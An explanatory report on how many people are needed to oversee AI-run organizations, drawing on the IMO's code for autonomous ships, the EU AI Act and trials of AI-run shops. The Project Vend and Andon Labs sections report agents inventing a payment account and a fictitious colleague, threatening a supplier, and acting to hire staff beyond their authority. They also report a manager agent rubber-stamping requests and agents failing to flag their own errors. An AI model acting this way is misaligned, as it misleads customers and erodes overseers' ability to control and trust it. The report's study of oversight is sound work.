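# How Few People Can Oversee an AI-Run Organization: What the Rules for Crewless Ships Suggest

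## Crewless ships, AI-run firms and the idea of a minimum crew

Minimum staffing rules set how many people, with which qualifications, must be on duty before a ship, a plant or an aircraft may operate. Most were written when people did the work. Software can now plan a ship's route, steer it and avoid other traffic. Some firms leave most of their daily decisions to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, such as ordering stock or answering customers. If software does nearly all the work, what determines the minimum number of people?

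No regulator has set a minimum number of people for AI-run firms, but shipping is further along. In May 2026, the safety committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the global regulator of international shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* for cargo ships that software or people ashore can operate. The Code describes what a shipping company must work out and show to a government before that government accepts the company's proposed staffing, but it sets no general number of people per ship. An AI-run firm can therefore borrow the procedure but not a figure.

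### How a conventional ship gets its minimum crew

Ships are a useful comparison because the law has long made a minimum crew a condition of sailing. The main treaty on ship safety, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), has a short regulation on "manning", or staffing. As quoted in the Nippon Foundation's *Ships' manning*, it commits governments to ensuring that their ships are "sufficiently and efficiently manned". Each ship must also have a minimum safe manning document, a certificate stating how many people it must have and what qualifications they need.

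The certificate comes from the Administration, the government of the state whose flag the ship flies. No country governs the high seas, so international law relies on these flag states to keep order there. According to i-law's *Ship Registration*, a legal textbook, states must take responsibility for the vessels that carry their flag in return for the freedom to sail.

"Sufficiently" is vague, so actual figures have to come from individual registries. The Isle of Man Ship Registry's *Minimum Safe Manning Requirements* (2023) gives guidance of seven people on deck for a ship of 3,000 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) or more. They are the master, who commands the ship and has overall responsibility for it, a chief mate, two more officers and three ratings (seafarers who are not officers). A ship with engines of 3,000 kilowatts or more needs another seven people, for a total of fourteen,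 plus a cook on longer voyages. Much of the deck figure comes from the need to have people on duty around the clock. The registry expects three watches, with the master normally outside the rota, so the other six provide one officer and one rating for each watch.

Automation already lowers the total. If the ship has approval to leave its engine room unattended for periods, the engine staff falls from seven to four and the crew from fourteen to eleven. Shipping has long replaced people with machinery, but always on a condition, and here the reduction lasts only as long as the equipment works. If the unattended system fails, the company must tell the registry, which reassesses the crew and may demand more engineers. At least two people should then staff the engine room.

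These figures are only guidance. The company assesses the tasks on board, including emergencies and the busiest periods, then proposes a crew and explains how that crew would cope. The Isle of Man Ship Registry accepts the proposal or sends it back. An approval lasts at most five years, and a change of trading area, machinery or operation that may affect the crew requires a new proposal. In exceptional cases the registry will consider a smaller crew than its tables give, but it wants evidence that a sister ship already sails with a crew that small and that the crew got its legal hours of rest.

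Such national guidance is based on principles of safe manning that IMO adopted in 2011, which list what a company should consider. No mathematical formula turns the list into a headcount, according to the Nautical Institute's *A Rough Guide to interpreting the Principles of Safe Manning*. The lack of a formula has mattered less than one might think for conventional ships, probably because two ships of the same size and engine power need similar work from their crews, so a registry can put the usual crew size in a table.

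### From automated ships to crewless ones

All of this assumed that the people were on board. According to the preamble to IMO's Code, the organization wrote its earlier rules on the assumption that every ship would carry at least a required minimum crew to do the tasks on board. The preamble adds that more automation and more remote operation "will require a different approach".

The ships in question go by the name of maritime autonomous surface ships, or MASS. A MASS is a ship which, to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction, and the words "to a varying degree" cover a lot of ground. When IMO began to review its treaties in 2018, it sorted the possibilities into four degrees:

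- Seafarers on board operate the ship, with some processes automated and software supporting their decisions.
- People at another location control the ship, and seafarers are on board.
- People at another location control the ship, and no seafarers are on board.
- The ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

IMO did not intend these degrees as a hierarchy, and it noted that a ship might operate at more than one degree during a single voyage. The definitions in the finished Code use "modes of operation" and treat each function separately. For example, if a ship steers itself while its crew looks after the cargo, the Code's provisions apply to the steering.

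IMO's Code defines a remote operations centre as a place away from the ship from which some or all of the ship's functions can be operated. The qualified people who work there are remote operators. The master remains a human being in every mode, but may now command from a remote operations centre if nobody is aboard. The Code uses "agent" for any human or software that performs or supervises a control action. Writers on AI use the word for software alone, as this report does with "AI agent".

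Ships with nobody aboard are still rare, though the number of successful trials is growing, according to the IMO's announcement of the Code, *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). One of the larger projects, Japan's MEGURI 2040, used four vessels and two remote operations centres in its second stage. *MASS Momentum* (Kei, 2026) describes a shift of attention from fully unmanned ships to a spectrum of supervised, autonomous and remotely supported operation, which still relies on people on board or ashore. Kei is a vice president at ABS, a classification society, which sets technical standards for ships and checks that ships meet them. The shift makes ships a better match for AI-run firms than the word "crewless" suggests, since in both cases a few people oversee work they do not do themselves.

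The legal scholar Shani Friedman thinks the Code has a central contradiction, because it defines autonomy as operation without human intervention but also requires human oversight and control. Working from an advanced draft, Friedman (2026) doubts in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* whether a completely autonomous function can exist in practice under such rules.

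The two requirements are probably compatible on paper. In the adopted text, "autonomous" describes processes or equipment that determine their own control actions "under specified conditions", while the duty of oversight falls on the people who manage the ship's operations. Software can choose every change of course while those conditions hold, and a person can stand ready for when they don't. But Friedman's doubt still matters for staffing. Under the Code, the responsible people are expected to "always be able and prepared to take over" from the software. If that is taken seriously, a highly autonomous ship may need more people than its technology would seem to require, because someone has to be ready even when there is nothing to do, and the same is true of a firm.

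### The Code's history, scope and timetable

Work on the Code took most of a decade. In 2018 three IMO committees, responsible for safety, legal matters and the facilitation of traffic, each began what the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) calls a regulatory scoping exercise. The safety committee planned first to check how each provision of the existing treaties might apply to ships with varying degrees of autonomy, and whether it ruled such ships out, and then to look for the best way to address what it found. To test the method, IMO had a group start with the rule that every ship must have plans for recovering people from the water, a task that is hard to imagine without a crew aboard. According to IMO's *Autonomous shipping*, the safety committee finished its review in May 2021 and the legal committee that July; the facilitation committee approved its results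 later.

The Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. It is voluntary for now. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more and any remote operations centres that operate them, and IMO has invited governments to apply it to smaller cargo ships as far as practicable. It does not cover passenger ships, warships or high-speed cargo craft. The Code applies to a ship within its scope only where the Administration finds that compliance with the other rules is impracticable or insufficient. It supplements SOLAS and uses the level of safety expected of a conventional ship as its standard throughout.

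The next step is an experience-building phase, in which governments are to report how the Code works in practice and where it needs amending. This phase has barely begun. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that the committee agreed to hold it, but that its working group ran out of time to discuss a framework. The committee asked for proposals to its next session, scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026). IMO plans to develop a mandatory version of the Code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

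Several delegations called those dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, while allowing that it might have to be revisited. The Cook Islands complained that the draft gave too little consideration to the human element. Another delegation said that nobody yet had enough experience of remote operations centres to decide whether one could count as an extension of the ship's bridge. The text that IMO adopted leaves that decision to each Administration. Anyone who borrows from the Code in 2026 is relying on the considered judgment of people who know ships well, but that judgment is based on little operating experience so far.

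### "Sufficient" people, and no number

IMO kept its old staffing formula and extended it to cover people ashore. A MASS, or a remote operations centre that operates one, should be "sufficiently, effectively and efficiently manned". There should be enough people to navigate safely, work safely in port, avoid fatigue and respond to system failures or emergencies. The ship needs a minimum safe manning document, and the remote operations centre needs one for each ship it operates. The document should make clear which posts are on board and which may be ashore.

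To determine how many people are enough, the company first has to describe what the ship will do and under what conditions, divide the tasks between people and software, and assess what could go wrong, including when equipment is working poorly or has failed. The crew is based on this analysis and has to satisfy the Administration. A table like the Isle of Man's would be hard to draw up for such ships, at least today, because two ships with the same tonnage and engines could need quite different crews if one leaves only the steering to software and the other leaves nearly everything to it.

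Firms vary at least as much as ships, which is a reason to expect that no single headcount would suit them either. They also have no equivalent of the Administration, since no public authority approves how many people oversee an AI-run firm. Whoever sets the number, whether a manager, a board or an insurer, has to do the company's part of the procedure and find someone else to do the government's part.

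### What counts as an AI-run firm

In this report, an AI-run firm is an organization in which AI agents make most operating decisions, while people supervise, approve exceptions and bear legal responsibility. Routine decisions go through without human review, and people see only the cases that the software flags or that someone selects to check. Far fewer firms meet this definition than use AI. An accountancy practice whose staff draft letters and check figures with a chatbot does not meet it, even if they use the chatbot heavily, because its accountants still decide what goes out.

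IMO had to draw a similar line. According to the Code's preamble, a ship is a MASS if autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces functions that the crew would otherwise perform; more automation alone is not enough. This test is looser than the one for firms, since "augments" covers a good deal of technology that leaves people in charge. The Code's function-by-function approach is easier to apply to firms. If a firm leaves pricing and purchasing to AI agents but has people handle hiring and lending, it makes sense to ask about minimum staffing for pricing and purchasing first, however the firm as a whole is classified.

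The example firm is a fictional online parts wholesaler that AI agents run day and night. Four cases an hour reach a person, and each takes 12 minutes on average. An undetected pricing error costs the firm 200 euros a minute.

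## What people still do in firms run by AI

How many people a firm needs depends first on how much work its agents leave to them. The example firm's figure of four cases an hour reaching a person is invented, and real figures are scarce. A few companies have let AI agents run small shops and described what happened. Makers of programming tools have also counted how often users approve, correct or stop an agent. The shops are tiny, and programming with an agent is a different job from overseeing one on watch, but these sources give a first idea of where people's time goes.

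### A vending business in an office

The fullest account of such a trial is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the trial with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. In spring 2025 they put an AI agent nicknamed Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, now an old model. It chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the office messaging system. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop. They also acted as the wholesaler, though Claudius was not told this.

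The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that Claudius sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them and for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

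On 31 March Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. By the next morning it was promising to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. When customers objected that software cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff before returning to normal. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or exactly how it ended.

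A second phase used newer models and better software. By December 2025 the business had spread to New York and London, and loss-making weeks had become rare. Revenue was still small, at $2,649 against a quarterly target of $15,000, according to one internal message. Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay for anything, so that it always had to check with a human before it bought stock. In the terms of IMO's Code, which treats each function separately, pricing and customer service were autonomous but purchasing was not.

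Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributes this to the two agents running on the same underlying model and sharing many blind spots. That is a reason to be wary of replacing a human approver with another copy of the agent that made the request.

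The more serious mistakes were about law and authority. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After someone reported thefts, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire and that the wage was well below California's minimum. After a muddled vote on what to call the AI manager, Claudius announced that an employee named Mihir was the real chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to take back control.

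Claudius didn't raise the alarm in any of these cases. People noticed the problems, mostly customers or colleagues who happened to be reading the messages. Many were also trying to trick the agent for fun, so an ordinary shop would probably see fewer such incidents, though it would also have fewer well-informed bystanders. Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support", both to deliver goods and stack shelves and to get them out of trouble with customers.

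### A shop and a café on the street

Andon Labs had started with a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a vending business for a year, over tens of thousands of steps. According to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the company's own account, the models of late 2024 did badly. One acted as if hackers had broken into its bank account, and it tried to contact the FBI. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline, and scores have kept rising. Running a business on real premises has proved harder, partly because of rent and wages.

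In April 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. The founders signed a three-year lease and gave $100,000 and a corporate credit card to Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also mismanaged the work schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

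Accounts differ on how much Luna decides alone. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, describes dozens of decisions a day on suppliers, prices, orders and work schedules, most of them made without human input. Luna takes broken tools, missing capabilities and strategic doubts to "the Board". SFGate's reporter got the impression that people still had to "rubber stamp" any decision. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instruction to check something in the back because he does not want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also keeps asking him to remove an electrical cover that it mistakes for a loose coaster. He still calls Luna a "decent manager". Only a log of who made each decision could settle the matter, and one online sceptic had asked for such a log.

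In August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the agent had forgotten the policy it wrote and acted only after a reminder. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs. That suspicion is reasonable, since the company now offers the software behind its shops to other businesses under the name Pion. But a company that sells autonomy has reason to play down human help, so the help it does admit to is easier to believe.

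The Stockholm café that Andon Labs opened the same month had a smaller budget, about $21,000. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, placed job advertisements, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Baristas made and served the coffee. Mona handled day-to-day ordering badly. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins, and on some days ordered bread too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited memory, which made it lose track of earlier orders.

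The baristas at a Stockholm café run by an AI called Mona caught many of its mistakes. Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. They later displayed its odder purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame", according to Andon Labs' account as quoted by Willison (2026). By May the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000. In November, customers still made fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days running Mona cost as much as the café took in, or more, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

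So the baristas ended up checking the purchasing too, which they could do because the eggs were in front of them. A firm that sells parts online through a contractor's warehouse may have nobody who sees what it buys, and would have to assign someone to check.

### How often people step in

Better data comes from programming, where agents have far more users. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) covers Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. But experienced users also let the agent run without any approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. Anthropic thinks people stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble. That is plausible, though the number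 of interruptions doesn't measure how closely anyone was watching in between.

Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that better agents need less attention per task. But at the new rate, a firm running about 64% more sessions would need as many interventions as before, and cheap, capable agents give firms a reason to run more of them.

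The study also found that when Claude Code paused on its own, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Requests for missing passwords or access made up 12% of these pauses, and requests for approval 11%. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In 5% of interruptions, they had changed their minds about what they wanted. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask more often than people stopped it.

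Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Human involvement was lower for the most complex work (67%) than for the simplest (87%), perhaps because nobody can approve every step of a long job. Claude classified the actions, and almost half of them were in software engineering, so these shares are at best a rough guide to other trades.

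Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most single actions are probably harmless, while a plan gives users something to disagree with, but such a high approval rate also suggests that people may be approving actions without reading the requests.

In August 2026 Anthropic began letting an automated check approve single actions by default. The check hands approval back to the user after it has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Cursor, which makes a competing programming tool, has a similar check and finds that it interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats. Step-by-step approval is therefore the part of human work disappearing fastest, at least in programming. None of these rates applies directly to a wholesaler.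 To convert interruptions per turn into cases per hour, a firm has to count what its own agents do.

### More output, and what happened to the reviewers

Interruptions are easy to count, but checking what agents have produced is less visible. The best evidence on this work comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they go in. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

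The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. Not all of the rise was due to the tools, and after removing company-wide trends, He and colleagues put the gain for each developer at about 1.5 times.

Developers did not revert a larger share of changes, and quick follow-up repairs gave no sign of trouble either. These coarse measures miss defects that take time to appear and code that becomes hard to maintain, but they are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

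Reviewing changed much more. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold and reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while automated tools reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The share on which a person wrote at least one review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

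These figures imply that people commented on about two-thirds more changes than before the mandate, and the number of reviewers had grown by a similar proportion. Careful checking grew with the number of reviewers and hardly at all with the amount of work to check. The company was not run by AI, since its developers still decided what to submit. But if the pattern holds elsewhere, a firm that doubles its agents' output and keeps the same number of staff will check a smaller share of the work, even if no one decides that it should.

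### One-person and zero-person companies

Some founders and journalists go further and describe companies with one employee or none. International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) reports that entrepreneurs are using agents in place of staff for tasks from answering sales emails to monitoring finances. The title is a forecast, and it refers only to employees. A founder with no staff may still depend on a freelance developer, a bookkeeper and a lawyer. If the firm could not operate safely or legally without their work, they should be counted too, just as a ship's manning document under IMO's Code includes posts ashore as well as on board.

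Firms described as having no people tend to have several once everyone who works for them is counted. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs speaks of zero human "decision-makers" in its businesses, but Fortune (2026) reports that the two full-time workers Luna hired for the San Francisco shop are formally employees of Andon Labs. At Project Vend, which ran only a few refrigerators, Anthropic thanks two people for looking after the machines in their own offices and two more for advice on sales. The project also involved Andon Labs' staff and the experiment's overseers. Nobody has published how many hours these people worked, which a staffing calculation would need.

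Andon Labs' shops are open to inspection. Anyone can walk into the one in San Francisco, talk to the clerk and see the exact sales on a screen. Such openness is unusual. For *We Went Looking for the Agentic Web*, Zinner (2026) searched for operations in which an agent held a continuing job, made decisions with consequences and left a record that outsiders could examine. Only a handful of sites qualified. Many others called themselves autonomous without showing what the agent could decide or who took responsibility for bad decisions, and most published no history of their mistakes. Zinner's own newsletter depends heavily on an agent, but Zinner decides what it publishes and answers for the content. Until more firms publish such records, a company's announcement that it has no staff is weak evidence that it can run without them.

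### Six kinds of human work

The work that people did in these cases falls into six kinds, which differ mainly in what sets them off.

| Kind of work | What sets it off | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | The agent is stuck or unsure and refers the case | Luna takes broken tools to its board |
| Approvals | A rule requires consent before an action | Claudius has to check with a person before buying stock |
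| Physical tasks | Goods or customers need handling | Baristas make coffee; staff refill the refrigerators |
| Legal acts | The law or another party needs someone it can hold to a commitment | Andon Labs employs the shop's workers; its founders sign the lease |
| Checking | A person looks without being asked | An employee stops the onion contract; reviewers comment on code |
| Changing goals | Results disappoint, or the owners want something else | Anthropic makes Claudius research a product before quoting a price |

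A single event can involve several of these. Luna's dismissal of the late worker was a legal act, because it ended a job with Andon Labs, and it also required a reminder from outside.

The six kinds of work will not shrink at the same rate. Software is already taking over approvals of single actions, and the number of exceptions per task seems to fall as models improve. Legal acts and changes of goal are rare and take few hours, but they need someone with the authority to perform them, and the law may also require a company to have a human director. The amount of physical work depends on the trade. A wholesaler can buy it from a warehouse contractor, but the contractor's workers then belong in the headcount too.

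Checking is hard to plan for because it produces no queue. When an agent refers a case, it creates a record, and a manager can count these records and staff for them. But nobody referred the onion contract or the 120 eggs. The example firm's four cases an hour are best read as exceptions and approvals, and don't include time for checking. The pricing error that costs the firm 200 euros a minute will not be among the four, because the agents would have to notice it before they could refer it.

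## Deciding what the people must be able to do

To find that pricing error, a person has to know roughly what the part should sell for. Hiring a second person who doesn't know that wouldn't help. A firm therefore has to decide what its overseers must be able to do before it works out how many it needs. IMO's Code follows the same order.

### The test of human oversight

The Code has two lists on oversight, one about people and one about software. The first, in paragraph 8.7.1 of the Code's second part, covers everyone who is responsible for managing the ship's operations, on board or ashore. IMO expects these people to be able to:

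- understand and interpret the system's outputs;
- supervise the system and verify its decisions, as appropriate;
- intervene or override the system if required.

The second list, in paragraph 10.7, tells software designers to give the same people the means to do all this. The software should supply accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information and show at any time how a task is going. People should be able to take over or adjust the software's behaviour soon enough to minimize risk and disruption. Firms tend to buy their agents from someone else, so they have to check them against the second list before they buy, because training can't help an overseer whose screen shows only that all is well.

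Suppose a pricing agent at the example firm offers a 40-euro brake disc for 4 euros. The overseer has to recognise that this is a mistake, not a clearance price. To verify this, the overseer has to look up what the firm paid for the disc, preferably in the supplier's invoice, because the agent may repeat its error when asked. To intervene, the overseer needs the access and the authority to withdraw the price. The overseer has to do all of this in time, because at a loss of 200 euros a minute, a 15-minute investigation costs 3,000 euros.

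Checking what the software reports is probably harder in a firm than on a ship. A remote operator can compare the software's account of the traffic with a camera picture, but a firm's agents write the only records of much of their work. A second agent is a weak check if it shares the first one's blind spots, as Claudius's manager did. Overseers need some evidence that the agents did not produce, such as a bank statement or a photograph from the warehouse.

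For navigation, IMO also calls for an override that is simple, immediate and independent of the system it overrides. A firm that can stop an agent only by sending it a message does not meet that standard. Cutting off the agent's access to the web shop or the bank account would come closer.

The words "as appropriate" in the first list matter too, because nobody could verify every decision. In navigation, the master must check and approve the voyage plan and any change to it, while the software may carry out the plan within set limits. Users of Claude Code similarly reject plans far more often than single actions. The wholesaler could have a person approve the pricing rules each week and check only a sample of the prices.

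Paragraph 8.7.2 is more demanding. It requires people to be always ready to take over, and they should be able to do so "without risk to the outcome of the task". IMO gives as its reason the limits to operating a ship without any human interaction. Stopping the software is not enough to meet this standard, because the ship still needs steering.

### From a description of the operation to a list of tasks

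The company works out the tasks in a series of documents. It begins with the concept of operations, a high-level description of the ship and what it is meant to do. IMO's model for this document has sections on the ship's functions, its equipment, its limits, any remote operations centre and the involvement of people, which includes the proposed minimum crew. The company has to re-evaluate the document whenever hardware, software, operations or management change. For an AI-run firm, a new version of the underlying model would surely count as a change of software, even if the supplier installed it without asking.

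The operational envelope is the part of the concept of operations that sets out what the ship can do and the conditions in which it can do so safely. These conditions include the area of operation, the weather, the traffic and the quality of the data link. One of IMO's examples is a cap on the number of other ships within six nautical miles. The example firm might set its envelope at 500 orders an hour, price changes of at most 10% a day and purchases from approved suppliers only.

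Each system on the ship also has its own limits, called its operational design domain. If a system goes outside these limits but the ship as a whole stays within its envelope, the ship is in a degraded state but can carry on. For instance, if the example firm's agents lose their feed of competitors' prices, they can still sell at yesterday's prices. A ship that leaves its envelope should enter a fallback state, a safe condition defined in advance.

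The third document, the task allocation summary, matters most for staffing. It sets out which tasks people do and which machines do in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. IMO wants enough detail for a reader to evaluate the operators' expected workload and the cognitive support they get. The form that accompanies the ship's certificate also has separate columns for who performs a function, who supervises it, and where each of them is.

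"The agents do the purchasing" would be too coarse an entry. The Code distinguishes four kinds of control action: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. In purchasing, agents might count the stock, forecast demand and place the order, while a person decides whether to buy. A short summary for the example firm could look like this, with invented limits and assignments:

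| Function | Normal | Abnormal | Emergency | What the overseer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing | Agents set prices within limits; overseer checks a sample | Agents hold the old price; overseer decides | Overseer freezes all prices or closes the shop | Recognise a wrong price; find the true cost |
| Purchasing | Agents order from approved suppliers | Overseer approves new suppliers and unusual quantities | Overseer blocks new orders and cancels open ones | Judge demand; read a supply contract |
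| Payments | Agents match invoices to deliveries and pay | Overseer phones a supplier whose bank details have changed | Overseer has the bank stop all payments | Read accounts; give the bank orders |
| Customer disputes | Agents grant refunds up to a limit | Overseer handles legal threats and repeated complaints | Overseer halts sales of a dangerous part and warns buyers | Apply consumer law; judge whether a part is safe |
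| Hiring contractors | Agents draft terms; overseer chooses and signs | Overseer settles disputes over pay or status | Overseer brings in a standby contractor | Apply employment law; commit the firm |
| Changes to the agents | Agents propose and test; overseer approves | Overseer restores the previous version | Overseer stops the agents and withdraws their access | Interpret test results; restore a version |

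The last column is a reason not to begin with the workload. The person on duty would need some knowledge of the parts trade, bookkeeping, two branches of law and software, and few people have all of these skills. The firm can put two people with different skills on duty, keep specialists on call or forbid the agents to do certain things at night. Any of these choices may affect the headcount more than the workload of four cases an hour does.

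Changes to the agents deserve the most caution, because one bad change can disrupt everything in the other rows. If agents could approve changes to themselves, they could also change the limits that determine when they contact a person.

### Qualifications for people ashore

Ship's officers hold certificates under the International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW), a 1978 treaty. Governments have argued for years over how far it should apply to people who operate ships from an office. MarineLink's *IMO Agrees on Relevance of STCW to Autonomous Shipping* reports IMO's 2023 position that the treaty applied to seafarers on board an autonomous ship but not to operators and masters ashore. The new Code would have to cover the people ashore, using the treaty's requirements as a basis.

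Some governments wanted firmer wording. In March 2025 Germany circulated a draft co-sponsored by the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom and three maritime and labour organizations. It would require remote operators who keep watch to meet the treaty's qualifications "as if they were seafarers serving on board a seagoing ship" (Council of the EU, *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code*, 2025). They would also need training in remote operation.

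The adopted chapter 14 is a compromise. It says a flag state's Administration "may" consider the treaty's training and watchkeeping standards for posts in a remote operations centre, wording that IMO's working group reaffirmed in May 2026. But it also says remote operators at every level of responsibility should have qualifications no lower than the treaty's, plus extra training for remote work. These provisions are compatible if the Code sets the level of skill and lets each flag state decide whether the treaty's own rules apply ashore. IMO deferred the details, planning guidance during the experience-building phase and mandatory standards later.

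The Code also allows an Administration to count remote work as sea service when an operator renews a certificate. An operator could then stay certified for years without going to sea.

The European Maritime Safety Agency commissioned Jung, Harre and colleagues to study whether people ashore need a seafarer's training. In *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres* (2023), they described the work on three types of ship (a small container feeder, a ferry and a bulk carrier), from voyage planning to emergencies. They used these tasks to work out the roles in a remote operations centre, then the skills each role needs, and finally a training course.

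Jung and colleagues concluded that remote operators need all the treaty's qualifications, "with very few exceptions". Their basic course takes 15 weeks, followed by 15 weeks of training on the job, and is open only to people who already hold a watch officer's certificate. The advanced course, for senior staff, also takes 15 weeks, followed by 8 on the job. They described these courses as proposals because too little is known about future demands to settle them.

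The study's approach makes this result less surprising. A study that starts from the work seafarers do now is likely to find that the job needs a seafarer, and this one concentrated on ships that people control remotely, not on ships that make their own decisions. Still, Jung and colleagues worked in the right order, from tasks to roles to skills, and a firm can follow the same order even if it ends up with quite different skills.

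Britain has gone further towards a qualification. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Pilot Framework* (2025) offers a general route to training and certification for remote operators who keep watch. It is voluntary, and the agency describes it as an initial package to try out, review and amend.

There does not appear to be an equivalent licence anywhere for overseers of AI-run firms, not even a voluntary one from a government. Unless its industry has its own rules, a firm can appoint anyone as overseer.

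Shipping requires people to know the trade first and the technology second, which seems a sensible approach to borrow. The Anthropic employee who stopped the onion contract knew about an old American law, and the baristas who objected to 120 eggs knew their own kitchen, but none of them needed to know much about AI. For most rows of the table, the example firm would do better to teach an experienced parts buyer about agents than to teach a programmer about parts. The exception is changes to the agents, where the programmer has the advantage.

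### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The nearest thing to a general legal standard for overseers is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which concerns systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. In the version adopted in 2024, the overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

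- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

Like paragraph 10.7 of the Code, Article 14 is mainly about design. Article 26 also requires the organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It does not prescribe a course or a certificate.

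Article 14 overlaps heavily with IMO's test, but it covers automation bias, which is in neither of the Code's lists. IMO left a Saudi proposal on human-automation interaction for the experience-building phase. More importantly for staffing, Article 14 does not require anyone to be able to do the system's work, so a person who can recognise trouble and bring the system to a safe halt may be enough. Under the Code, that person should also be ready to carry on with the task.

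Article 14 sets a minimum number of people for only one use, identifying people remotely from biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Because this minimum applies to each decision, it does little to show how many people a whole operation needs.

Most of what the example firm does would fall outside the article. High-risk systems are either safety-related parts of certain regulated products, such as machinery, or systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes critical infrastructure, education, credit scoring of individuals and recruitment. It does not include pricing or ordering brake discs. Only one of the table's six rows, hiring contractors, could be on it. The list covers access to self-employment, but that would probably apply only if the agents screen individual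 people, not warehouse companies.

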